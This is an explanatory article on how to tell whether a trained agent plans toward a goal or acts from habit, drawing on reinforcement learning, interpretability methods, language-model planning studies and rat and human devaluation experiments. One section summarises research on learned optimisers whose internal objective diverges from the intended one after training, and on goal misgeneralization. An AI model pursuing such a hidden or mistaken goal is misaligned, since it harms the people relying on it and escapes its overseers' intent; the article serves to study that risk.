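# How to tell whether a trained agent plans from a goal or acts from habit

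## Why planning and habit can produce the same behaviour

In psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat in a maze, a person choosing lunch or a program that plays chess. Training changes how an agent acts by giving it experience, usually with rewards for some results and penalties for others. A well-trained agent reaches its goal most of the time. It may do this by representing the goal and working out how to get there, or it may have learned the correct action for every situation it has met before without representing a goal at all. People who watch it tend to conclude that it is planning in either case. Psychologists have long studied this difference in animals, calling the two kinds of behaviour goal-directed action and habit. Machine-learning researchers now look for it in neural networks, which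 are programs built from many simple numerical units, with connection strengths that training adjusts.

A *policy* is the mapping from what an agent observes, and its memory, to what it does. Anything that acts has a policy, including a grandmaster and a lookup table that pairs chess positions with moves, so someone could know an agent's policy perfectly and still not know how the agent gets from the situation to the action. Usually nobody knows the whole policy, because observers see the agent only in a limited set of situations, most of them much like the ones it trained on. In those situations, an agent that plans and an agent that acts from habit may behave identically.

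An action is *goal-directed* when the agent represents its outcome, currently values that outcome, and represents the action as leading to it. A *habit* is a response that the situation triggers without using the outcome's current value. A commuter who takes the office exit on a day off is acting from habit, because the turn's original purpose plays no part in today's turn. Working out a route takes time and computation on every trip, while looking up a stored answer takes almost none of either. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of storage as a general solution to the trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. When the environment doesn't change, the stored answers are also correct.

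### Five agents in two rooms

Suppose an agent stands in a start room with two doors. Left leads to room A, which holds food worth 10 to the agent, and Right leads to room B, which holds water worth 5. During training the agent goes through both doors many times, and when training ends it goes Left. At least five different computations would make it go Left.

The simplest case is a fixed response. The agent stores only a link between the start room and going Left, without storing a number or anything about the food.

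A second agent works from cached values. A *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good an action is, which changes only through new experience of taking that action. In the start room this agent holds two numbers, 10 for Left and 5 for Right, and takes the larger. A standard way to learn such numbers is Q-learning, which applies the following update after each step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

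Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and in this example it is 1. Eating brings the reward, so the value of eating in room A rises first. The value of going Left rises only on later trips, when the agent walks from the start room into room A and the update carries part of room A's value back one step. Jensen (2023) describes the same gradual spread, from the rewarding state to the states before it, in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. The value that reaches the start room is only the number 10, which contains no information that the reward was food.

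The *successor representation* keeps the label. It is a stored prediction of which states will follow an action, which the agent can combine with new values without any search. For each action it holds the expected number of future visits to every other state, M(s, a, s′), and it keeps the worth of each state, R(s′), in a separate list. To score an action it multiplies and adds:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

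In M, Left has an entry of 1 for room A and for food, and 0 for room B and water. Empty rooms are worth nothing and food is worth 10, so Left scores 1 × 10 = 10. The same calculation gives Right a score of 5, so the agent goes Left. It learns the entries of M much as the cached-value agent learns its values, one step at a time as it walks the route.

The remaining two agents search. Both have a model of what each step leads to, and they chain the steps together when they choose. *Forward search* starts from the present state and works onward. Left gives room A, room A gives food, and food is worth 10. Right gives room B, room B gives water, and water is worth 5. This is easy with two rooms, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with depth, as Jensen points out. With two options at each step, there are over a million possible twenty-step routes. In practice, agents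 that search therefore often look only a few steps ahead and use a cached value for whatever lies beyond, so a single decision can be part planning and part habit.

*Backward search* starts at the goal and works back to the present state. For example, food is worth the most, room A leads to food, and Left leads to room A, so the agent goes Left. This takes less computation than searching forward when many paths lead away from the present state and few lead into the goal.

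As long as nothing changes, we cannot tell the five agents apart by their choices, even after ten thousand more trials in the same two rooms.

### Two changes that separate them

*Outcome devaluation* makes an outcome worthless after training and tests whether the agent stops working for it. Psychologists have long used the method on rats. In the example, the value of food falls from 10 to 0. The agent has to learn this outside the start room, say by eating its fill elsewhere. Niv, Joel and Dayan treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities in *A normative perspective on motivation*, and a full stomach changes that mapping but not the rooms or doors. The tester then returns the agent to the start room and records its first choice.

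The agent with the fixed response still goes Left. The agent with cached values does too, because its value of 10 for Left can change only when it goes Left again. The successor representation multiplies its old prediction by the new worth and gets 0 for Left and 5 for Right, so the agent goes Right. Forward search checks the same two routes as before and now finds that Right leads to the better outcome. Backward search starts from water, which is now the best outcome available, and traces it back to Right.

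A *transition change* alters where actions lead but not what the outcomes are worth. Food is again worth 10 and water 5, but rooms A and B swap contents. The tester places the agent directly in room A, where it finds water, and then in room B, where it finds food. The agent learns of the swap only from these placements and never walks to either room from the start room.

Both searchers now go Right, because changing one link in the model changes all the routes that use that link. The agent with cached values has learned new values for actions inside the rooms, but its values for the two doors are still the old ones, so it goes Left. The successor representation fails in the same way. Its predictions for rooms A and B are up to date, but its prediction for going Left from the start room still includes food, so it wrongly computes a value of 10.

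| Agent | What it uses in the start room | Before any change | Food falls to 0 | A and B swap contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | A link from the start room to Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Cached values | Two numbers, 10 for Left and 5 for Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Successor representation | Stored predictions of what follows each door, and the current worth of food and water | Left | Right | Left |
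| Forward search | A one-step model, followed from the start room onward | Left | Right | Right |
| Backward search | A one-step model, followed from the best outcome back | Left | Right | Right |

Carvalho and colleagues derive the same predictions for a similar task with human players, who coped better with changed rewards than with changed transitions. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated larger mazes in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017). When a reward appeared in a new place, an agent using the successor representation found the way at once, but one using cached values did not. When a barrier closed the usual path, both failed. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that would let a method pass a task it had failed.

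The table rests on assumptions, including one about what counts as a state, and a tester who forgets them will misread a result. The predictions for the swap hold if food and water are separate states that the agent reaches from the rooms. If the agent instead represents room A as a place worth 10 and room B as a place worth 5, the swap only changes what the two places are worth, and an agent that uses the successor representation passes.

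Replay can also make the prediction fail. Some agents rehearse remembered or simulated steps between real ones and apply the ordinary learning update to them, a scheme known as Dyna. With enough rehearsal after the swap, the cached value of Left will fall even if the agent never goes through the door again, and an agent that only looks up stored values when it chooses will pass both tests. Russek and colleagues note that such rehearsal can match the results of planning, but not when there is too little time for it or the situation is truly new.

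The example's small size also matters, because an agent that stores one value for each room and looks one step ahead would pass. After the swap, it would have a low value for room A and a high one for room B, so it would choose Right because that leads to room B. The cached-value method in Russek and colleagues' simulations had the same one-step look-ahead, but it failed because the reward was many steps away. A real test needs a longer route than the one in this example.

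The successor representation also works less well on longer routes, because it predicts what will follow *if the agent keeps behaving as it used to*. Jensen describes an agent that had learned to turn right at the start of a small maze. When a large reward appeared in the bottom left corner, which the old policy almost never reached, the agent kept turning right even though its record of the rewards was up to date. An agent that uses the successor representation therefore adapts to some changes in reward but not others, depending on where its old policy usually took it.

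Even when the agent passes a devaluation test, it does so without any search. Its choice is still goal-directed by the definition above, because it represents food, values food at the current rate, and represents Left as leading to food. An agent that passes the test can therefore be called goal-directed, but it may not be able to compose a route, which the swap tests more directly.

Neither test can distinguish forward search from backward search, because both kinds of search use the same model and lead to the same choice. They differ only in the order in which they assemble the route.

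### How an agent trained and what it computes

The terms *model-free* and *model-based* apply to methods. A model-free method, such as Q-learning, learns values or actions directly. A model-based method learns a model of what leads to what and uses it. Neuroscientists often equate model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed action. Some people then apply the same equation to artificial agents and conclude that a network trained with a model-free method cannot plan.

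That inference fails in both directions. A Dyna agent may learn a model and use it heavily during training, but then choose its actions from cached values. Conversely, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argued that a single network with model-free training could plan if it came to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations (the numbers that its units hold while it processes an input). They contrasted this with PlaNet, an agent with a built-in search procedure. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead with a learned transition model, and scores the results with a learned reward model. Any planning in an ordinary network would be harder to locate than PlaNet's search, because it would be spread across millions of unlabelled numbers.

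There is at least one good example of an agent learning to plan through model-free training. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that a network trained on Sokoban without being given a model of the game forms plans internally and acts on them. It seems to build these plans by extending paths both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The training method is a clue to what an agent is likely to compute, but the safest way to find out what it does compute is to test it.

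Equating habit with cached values causes a separate difficulty. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, argue that habits may involve no values at all and may strengthen through repetition, whether or not the action is rewarded. In one of their simulations, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and after 1,000 trials the odds reversed. The value-learning part of the agent soon switched to B, but the repetition-driven part kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. The fixed response and the cached value are therefore different mechanisms, although they give identical answers across the table, and their behaviour differs once the agent can experience the changed environment for itself. Both produce habits under the definition used here, because neither uses the outcome's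 current value.

### Four ways to look inside a network

Behavioural tests work on rats, people and software, but they have limits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that behavioural measures of goal-directedness falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. In artificial networks, researchers can also read and change any activation, and they rely mainly on four techniques.

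A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activations. In the two-room task, they could vary the contents of the rooms between runs, record the activations in the start room, and train a probe to tell from them whether food lies behind the left-hand door. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it. The probe may also be working out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw puzzle position, and these did far worse than probes on the agent's activations. The choice of property also matters, because a fixed tendency to go Left may be as easy to read from the activations as a plan to go Left.

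*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and measures how the output changes. A researcher could run the agent once with food worth 10 and once with food worth 0, then copy a few activations from the second run into the first. If the agent now turns Right, its choice depends on information about the food's worth in those activations. If the two inputs differ in several ways, the researcher can't tell which difference caused the change.

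*Ablation* removes a component or feature, usually by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, used a mild form of it on a Sokoban network of the same general design. They had identified 59 channels (grids of activations, with one number for each square of the board) that appeared to hold the future paths of the boxes and the player. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Since removing more channels usually does more harm, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. Without a control like this, an ablation shows little, because damaging enough of almost any network makes it perform worse.

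*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to change what it does. If adding the direction that represents "food is behind the right-hand door" sends the agent Right, then that representation can control the choice. Bush and colleagues similarly intervened on their agent's plan representations and got it to form and carry out plans they had chosen. Strong steering can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so the method shows what a representation can do but leaves some doubt about what it ordinarily does.

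An agent with a successor representation could give positive results on all four tests. It stores the prediction that food follows Left, so a probe could find that prediction, and patching, ablating or steering it would change the agent's choice. To show that a network searches, researchers need evidence of the intermediate steps and of how the network builds the route, as well as evidence that it represents where the route ends.

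### Why the difference matters for AI safety

An agent that represents a goal can find new routes to it in situations that its training never covered. A habit tends to fail in unfamiliar settings, usually in an obvious way, whereas a planner with the wrong goal stays competent. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known account of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They suggested that training might produce a network that itself searches for whatever scores well on some internal objective, and that this objective might match the intended one during training and diverge afterwards. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. They also held that whether a system is an optimiser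 depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it. A learned planner of this sort was largely a conjecture at the time, and the Sokoban agents are a small, harmless instance. Ngo and colleagues add that giving a planner a more accurate model of the world, the usual remedy for poor performance, can backfire because it makes the planner better at reaching whatever goal it has, including a wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes trained agents that competently pursued the wrong thing. They trained with a coin in a fixed place and, when the coin was elsewhere, travelled capably to the wrong position. But an agent could do that either by searching for a route to a place it values or by running a well-practised routine for moving in one direction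 and avoiding obstacles, and which of these it is doing affects what we should expect when someone blocks the way.

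## Deciding what claim the test has to support

When someone says that the agent in the two-room example plans, they may mean that its activations in the start room already contain information about room A. They may also mean that it worked out where both doors lead before it moved, which takes far more evidence to establish. A tester who has not settled on the meaning can run a sound experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most claims that an agent plans come down to one of four, listed here from weakest to strongest:

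1. Presence: the agent's activations contain information about a future state, action or word.
2. Influence: that information changes what the agent does now. This is *look-ahead*, the use of information about future states or moves in choosing the present one.
3. Goal dependence: the agent represents an outcome, and its choice changes when the worth of the outcome or the way to reach it changes.
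4. Comparison: the agent works out where several courses of action would lead and chooses between them by their results.

Presence is a very weak claim. It holds even for the agent with a fixed response. That agent's activations contain "go Left", and Left has always led to food, so a probe can predict food from the activations. Comparison is not enough to show planning either, because the agent with cached values compares two numbers without working out where either door leads.

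Some claims about planning concern only the plan an agent produces. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) splits the planning ability of language-model agents into separate competences and pairs each with a property that a program can check. For example, an agent shows means-ends reasoning if its plan reaches the goal, and it recognises infeasibility if it reports that no plan exists exactly when none does. These checks are exact, but an agent can pass them by recalling a memorised plan, so they cannot settle any of the four claims.

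### Why predicting the future is not enough

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue against treating the presence of information about future output as planning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, even though the model has no need to plan them.

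When this model is about to write 4, its activations represent 4. A probe trained on many such runs learns the counting rule that puts 10 three steps after 4, so it can predict 10 from those activations even if the model does not represent 10.

The usual control, a comparison probe on the raw input like the one Bush and colleagues used, would expose the problem in this model, since "0, 2" is enough to predict 10. But it would miss the same problem in a model that must first solve a long sum and then count up in twos from the answer. A linear probe on the raw text cannot do the sum, while a probe on the activations can read off the answer and predict the number three steps later. The second probe would easily beat the first, even though the model is still only adding two each time.

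It also causes trouble for experiments that change a model's activations. If a tester replaces the activations for 4 with those for 14, the model writes 14, 16, 18 and 20 instead of 4, 6, 8 and 10. The change affects a number three steps away and all the numbers leading up to it, even though the model is only counting. We can rule out planning here only because we know that the altered activations represent the present number and not the later one. In a real network, the tester has to judge what the activations represent. Hanna and Ameisen work with *features*, which are patterns of activation that ideally each respond to a single concept. They count a feature as representing the planned word if it directly makes that word more likely, or if the word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. A feature for 4 that also made nearby even numbers slightly more likely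 might therefore be counted as representing a planned number.

A good test task is one in which the agent needs information about a later step to get the present step right. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) proposes a minimal example. Several arms lead out from a start node, and the model must write the path to a named node at the end of one of them. Once it has written the first node of an arm, each later node follows from the one before. Only the choice of arm requires information from the far end. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) describes a version in which a model that picks an arm at random and then follows it is right half the time. The first step is therefore the place to look for planning, because following the previous node doesn't help there.

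### What the published criteria require

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, define presence and influence separately. They studied rhyming couplets, where the last words of the two lines rhyme. A *planning-compatible representation* exists at a given layer and position in the text if a probe there predicts the coming rhyme word substantially better than probes at other positions do. The same place is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme. Most of the models they tested had no such site at the line break, even when probes there predicted the rhyme word well. They suggest that the line break may only collect information from the last word of the first line, which no later computation uses.

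Even a causally active site may affect only the rhyme word and not the rest of the line. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) therefore look at the words leading up to the rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could settle on "rabbit" at once and write towards it, or it could start writing and find a rhyme at the last word. The second is *improvisation*, which means choosing a word or action only when it is due. Nainani and colleagues count a model as planning if it has a feature that meets two conditions. First, the later word must be among those the feature most strongly promotes. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between that and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. They label a case "can't say" if the later word is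 already in the prompt or if the suppression produces nonsense.

An experiment can refute this definition, but a change in the intermediate words doesn't necessarily mean that they were preparation for the later one. Suppressing a feature for animals in general might change the next word, and the line might then continue in a way that no longer leads to "rabbit". Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is incomplete and rests on working assumptions, including that a feature which promotes a word is related to that word.

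Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition. To count as planning, a representation must cause the model to write a particular later word or concept, and must also cause it to write a context that *licenses* (fits) that word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the article "an" is right only because "accountant" is coming. They contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" even without that representation, so the example fails their second condition.

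Licensing is hard to measure. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) require that the words in between make the planned word more likely. To check this, they take the second line of a couplet on its own, delete its last word and have the model fill the gap. If the line was leading up to a particular rhyme, the model should still produce words with that rhyme more often than chance.

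None of this shows that the model values the word it is heading for. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is goal-directed only if the animal knows how the action relates to the outcome (the *belief criterion*) and wants the outcome (the *desire criterion*). Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, add that the belief and the desire must combine rationally to produce the action. According to Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, experimenters assess desire with outcome devaluation or a similar test. To establish belief, they must also show that the change in behaviour depends on the link between the action and the outcome.

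Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that shows why belief needs its own test. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then changed the rule so that any peck cancelled the food. The pecking died away, so food began to follow the signal again, which brought the pecking back. The bird went through this full cycle twice in 40 trials. Its expectation of food influenced its behavior, but it can hardly have been pecking because it believed that pecks produced food.

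Heyes and Dickinson present the criteria as a practical guide and warn that an animal can fail them even if its behaviour is goal-directed. For example, hungry rats that are made thirsty adjust their behaviour only if they have previously consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the switch does not make them want the sugar solution more, so an experimenter who saw no change in their behaviour could not conclude that it is not goal-directed.

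Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that another sign of a represented goal is its ability to combine with other goals and with new knowledge. They imagine a rat that can fetch a big cheese and a blue one, or the big cheese and a pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing the blue and pink ones. If it combined the goals first, it would work out a route to all three. A tester could give an artificial agent a similar pair of tasks and then ask for both at once, although a failure might only mean that the combined problem was too hard.

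Bush and colleagues' criteria for their Sokoban agent are the closest to comparison. Under these criteria, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions also required an explicit model of the world, but Bush and colleagues accept any method of predicting consequences. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists of cases in which it abandons or improves a poor plan, and is more qualitative than their results from probes and interventions.

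*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks its finding into statements that others can check separately. One is that the agent revises a plan when its route is "infeasible or inferior". These are different abilities, because an agent can discover that a route is blocked by considering that route alone, but must compare it with another to discover that it is inferior. The aim in Sokoban never changes, so checking these statements does not test whether the agent would stop pushing boxes if the targets became worthless.

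| Criterion | Presence | Influence | Goal dependence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui, planning-compatible representation | Required | No | No | No |
| Ma and Rui, causally active site | Required | On the later word only | No | No |
| Nainani and colleagues | Required | Required | No | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Required | Required, and the earlier words must fit the later one | A represented target, but no test of its value | No |
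| Heyes and Dickinson | Inferred from behaviour | Required | Required | No |
| Bush and colleagues | Required | Required | Not tested separately | Evaluation required, though perhaps of one plan at a time |

### Two meanings of "backward planning"

In work on search, "backward" describes the order of a computation, as in the backward search of the two-room example. Bush and colleagues use the word this way when they describe their Sokoban agent. In papers on language models, *backward planning* means that a word chosen in advance changes the words written before it. Hanna and Ameisen describe this as working back from a goal, but their criterion concerns what the planned word affects, not the order in which the model computes. They call a representation that causes a later word *forward planning*, which is also unrelated to forward search.

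A simple program can search backward from a goal without its choice of a later word affecting the words before it. Suppose a program answers questions about the two rooms. When a user asks which door leads to food, it starts from food, finds room A, then finds the left-hand door and writes "The answer is left". It would have written "The answer is" whichever door it had found.

A second program completes sentences about jobs from a stored list. For the sentence about financial records, it looks up "accountant", then the article stored with that word, and writes "an accountant". If someone changes the stored job to "biologist", the article changes to "a". The later word determines the earlier one, which is backward planning in text, but the program only looks things up. Experiments on couplets or articles therefore cannot show by themselves that a language model searches.

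### Whether the division is sharp

The definitions make an action either goal-directed or a habit, but a single choice may be partly both, as when a search ends in cached values. Dickinson and Pérez hold that two systems run in parallel and that their outputs add together. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, fitted models of this kind to 60 people. The participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target on a screen, and in some blocks the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. Occasionally two targets appeared, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the sequence favoured sometimes the better key and sometimes the worse. In the simplest model with both kinds of control, the chance of pressing the better key was

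p = σ(θ_Q ΔQ + θ_R ΔR), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here ΔQ is the difference in learned value between the better and the worse key, ΔR is the difference in how often the person had pressed each key after the same two previous presses, and the two θs are weights. Suppose that ΔQ is 0.6 and the weights are 5 on ΔQ and 2 on ΔR. With no habit favouring either key, the person picks the better one 95% of the time. If the person has always pressed the worse key at this point in the sequence, ΔR is −1 and the figure falls to 73%. Calling that behaviour simply goal-directed or simply habitual would be misleading. The weight on habit also varied, since participants suppressed the habit when it conflicted with their goal and exploited it when the two agreed.

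Mixed behaviour can still come from two separate mechanisms. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) argues for separate systems that interact. Miller and colleagues make a more fundamental objection to the usual division. They argue that model-free and model-based methods both belong to a single goal-directed system and lie on a continuum, from simple associations with cached values to detailed knowledge of outcomes and transitions. They draw a sharp boundary between that whole system and habits that form by repetition.

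The idea that repetition alone can form a habit is over a century old. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* recounts that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed both a law of effect, by which rewarded actions recur, and a law of exercise, by which people repeat actions regardless of reward. *Habits without values* (2019) presents a model of habit based only on repetition, and the model reproduces the classic result that habits persist after the outcome loses its value.

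The disagreement affects what the labels mean. The "goal-directed" part of Wagner and colleagues' model learns a single value for each position from the rewards that follow. Under the definitions used here, that is a cached value and therefore a habit. Two researchers could agree about exactly how an agent computes its choice and still disagree about whether it was acting from habit. They would be less likely to disagree if they asked whether, and how strongly, the choice depended on the outcome's current worth.

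The answer can also depend on which choice a tester examines. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* contrasts the cached-value view of habits with an account in which habits are sequences of actions that a planner selects as a whole. For example, a commuter might decide to drive to work for a nine o'clock meeting, then make every turn by rote. A tester who cancelled the meeting before the commuter left home would find goal-directed behaviour, while one who closed a road halfway to work might find a habit.

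## Tests that change what an outcome is worth

Devaluing an outcome for a rat takes more work than cancelling a commuter's meeting. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. While the rat has no lever to press, the experimenter makes the food unattractive. The rat either eats its fill or eats some of the food and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick.
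3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.
4. The experimenter counts the presses and compares them with those of rats that still like the food.

A rat that presses less than the comparison rats has combined two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. It could not do this with only a fixed response or a cached value. If the rat presses just as much, researchers usually conclude that pressing has become a habit.

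### Why the test gives no reward

Steps 2 and 3 prevent the rat from learning anything new about pressing. If it pressed, ate and then fell ill, the illness would punish pressing and so weaken even a habit.

The same thing can happen during the test. Suppose an agent holds a cached value of 10 for one lever and 5 for another, its learning rate is 0.2, and the food from the first lever is now worth nothing. If the tester delivers that food after every press, each press moves the first lever's value a fifth of the way to zero, so 10 becomes 8, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. After four presses the agent switches levers. It looks sensitive to the food's worth, but it has only learned from those presses that the first lever no longer brings reward.

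Rats do this too. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as the comparison rats while pressing delivered nothing, but clearly less once it delivered pellets again. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that this adjustment is as fast after long training as after moderate training. A tester who kept delivering rewards during the test would therefore find almost no habits.

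Withholding the food has a drawback, because pressing for nothing also lowers a cached value, and rats in every group gradually stop. The comparison group corrects for this, since the missing food affects both groups alike. But Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the gap between the groups is often widest early in the test. An average over a long test can therefore hide a real effect.

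The comparison rats should also have been made ill, because illness might make any rat less active. In Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), rats earned one food by pressing and received another food free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less. A later test with food confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Without such a check, a rat that kept pressing might simply still like the food.

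### What long training does

The rats in those experiments had little training. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes how Adams tested the effect of more training in 1982. Every press earned a reward, and training ended after either 100 or 500 rewards. Half of each group then learned to dislike the food. In a test without food, this aversion made the 100-reward rats press less but had little effect on the 500-reward rats. Once pressing delivered food again, all the rats with an aversion cut back, including the 500-reward rats. They still disliked the food, so its worth had apparently stopped affecting how much they pressed in the test without food.

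This is the classic evidence that *overtraining*, or practice far beyond what learning the task requires, turns actions into habits. Adams's follow-up experiments showed that other factors matter besides the number of presses. Some rats pressed about as often as the 500-reward group but earned only 100 rewards. They remained sensitive to the food's worth if training took two days, but not if it took ten. Other rats got most of their food free, with the levers withdrawn, and made only as many rewarded presses as a lightly trained group. They also became insensitive, so experience with the food seems to matter as well as practice at pressing.

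The reward schedule also affects the result. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams gave some rats food after a certain number of presses, and others food for the first press after a certain time had passed. Only the rats on the timed schedule kept pressing for food they had come to dislike. On a timed schedule, pressing faster earns little extra food, which may weaken the rat's sense that pressing produces food.

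Other laboratories got different results. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several responses and rewards, and found that even extensively trained responses remained sensitive to changes in the rewards' value. Watson and colleagues report that the effect of overtraining on habits has been hard to replicate when rewards depend on the number of presses, and that rats with two actions for two outcomes tend to stay goal-directed. Someone testing an artificial agent therefore cannot assume that a long training run has produced habits, especially if the agent had several goals.

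### Breaking the link between action and outcome

*Contingency degradation* leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes it depend less on pressing. One way to measure the dependence is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose food arrives in 10% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter starts giving free food in 10% of the other seconds, ΔP falls to 0 and pressing is pointless. If pressing instead cancels food that would have come anyway, an arrangement called an omission schedule, ΔP is −0.1 and the rat gets more food by leaving the lever alone.

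Dickinson and three colleagues used an omission schedule with rats in 1998. The rats pressed two levers for pellets until they had earned 120 from each, or 360 from each in the overtrained group. Both levers then continued to deliver pellets, but sugar solution also arrived about every 30 seconds, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. The lightly trained rats pressed that lever less, while the overtrained rats kept pressing both.

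The result agrees with the devaluation experiments and adds evidence about the animal's belief about what an action does, which devaluation alone only partly tests. But the rats experienced the new arrangement while they pressed, so an animal with only cached values would also have eventually pressed less. A slow decline is therefore weak evidence of goal-directed action. Watson and colleagues note that most habit research relies on devaluation alone.

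### What a failure to change can mean

Both tests infer a habit when behavior doesn't change. Balleine and Dezfouli object that an animal may also keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten which action earns which food, or has trouble combining what it knows with what it wants. Small experiments add to the problem because they often miss real differences. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) point out in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that a person may keep responding because of a strong habit, or because of a normal habit and weak goal-directed control, and the test can't distinguish the two.

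A group average can make a whole group look goal-directed when only some of its members clearly are. Watson and colleagues describe a study by Pool and others in which about a third of the participants worked less for a devalued food and the rest made no clear distinction. The average effect was still significant, so the standard analysis would have classified the whole group as goal-directed. The same could happen with copies of a network trained from different random starting points, which is a good reason to report each copy separately.

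The best reply to the charge of confusion comes from brain studies. Nelson describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which rats were trained long enough to form habits. Intact rats kept pressing a lever for a devalued food, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, pressed less. Coutureau and Killcross inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats, and the rats became sensitive to the food's worth again. They must still have known what pressing produced, because inactivating brain tissue could hardly have taught them. Something had been keeping that knowledge from controlling their pressing, which is much closer to positive evidence of a habit than a failed test is.

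Another objection is that an apparent habit may serve a different goal. Watson and colleagues discuss De Houwer's example of a cinema-goer who eats stale popcorn. The cinema may trigger the eating, or the person may want popcorn of any quality as part of the evening. Watson and colleagues reply that some slips plainly serve no current goal, such as driving to work at the weekend when you meant to visit a friend. This answer works well for people, who can say what they meant to do, but it helps less with a rat or a network.

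### Five failures to produce habits in people

If repetition creates habits, long training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found this in a study of 31 people, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the effect in five experiments and failed each time.

| How the outcome lost its worth | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
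|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the shock electrodes on one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Removing an earpiece that played unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Announcing that some coins had become worthless | 43, each with both amounts of training | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Eating one of two snacks until full, New York | 64 | 2 sessions in one day | 12 sessions over three days |
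| Eating one of two snacks until full, Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks in one day | 96 blocks over three days |

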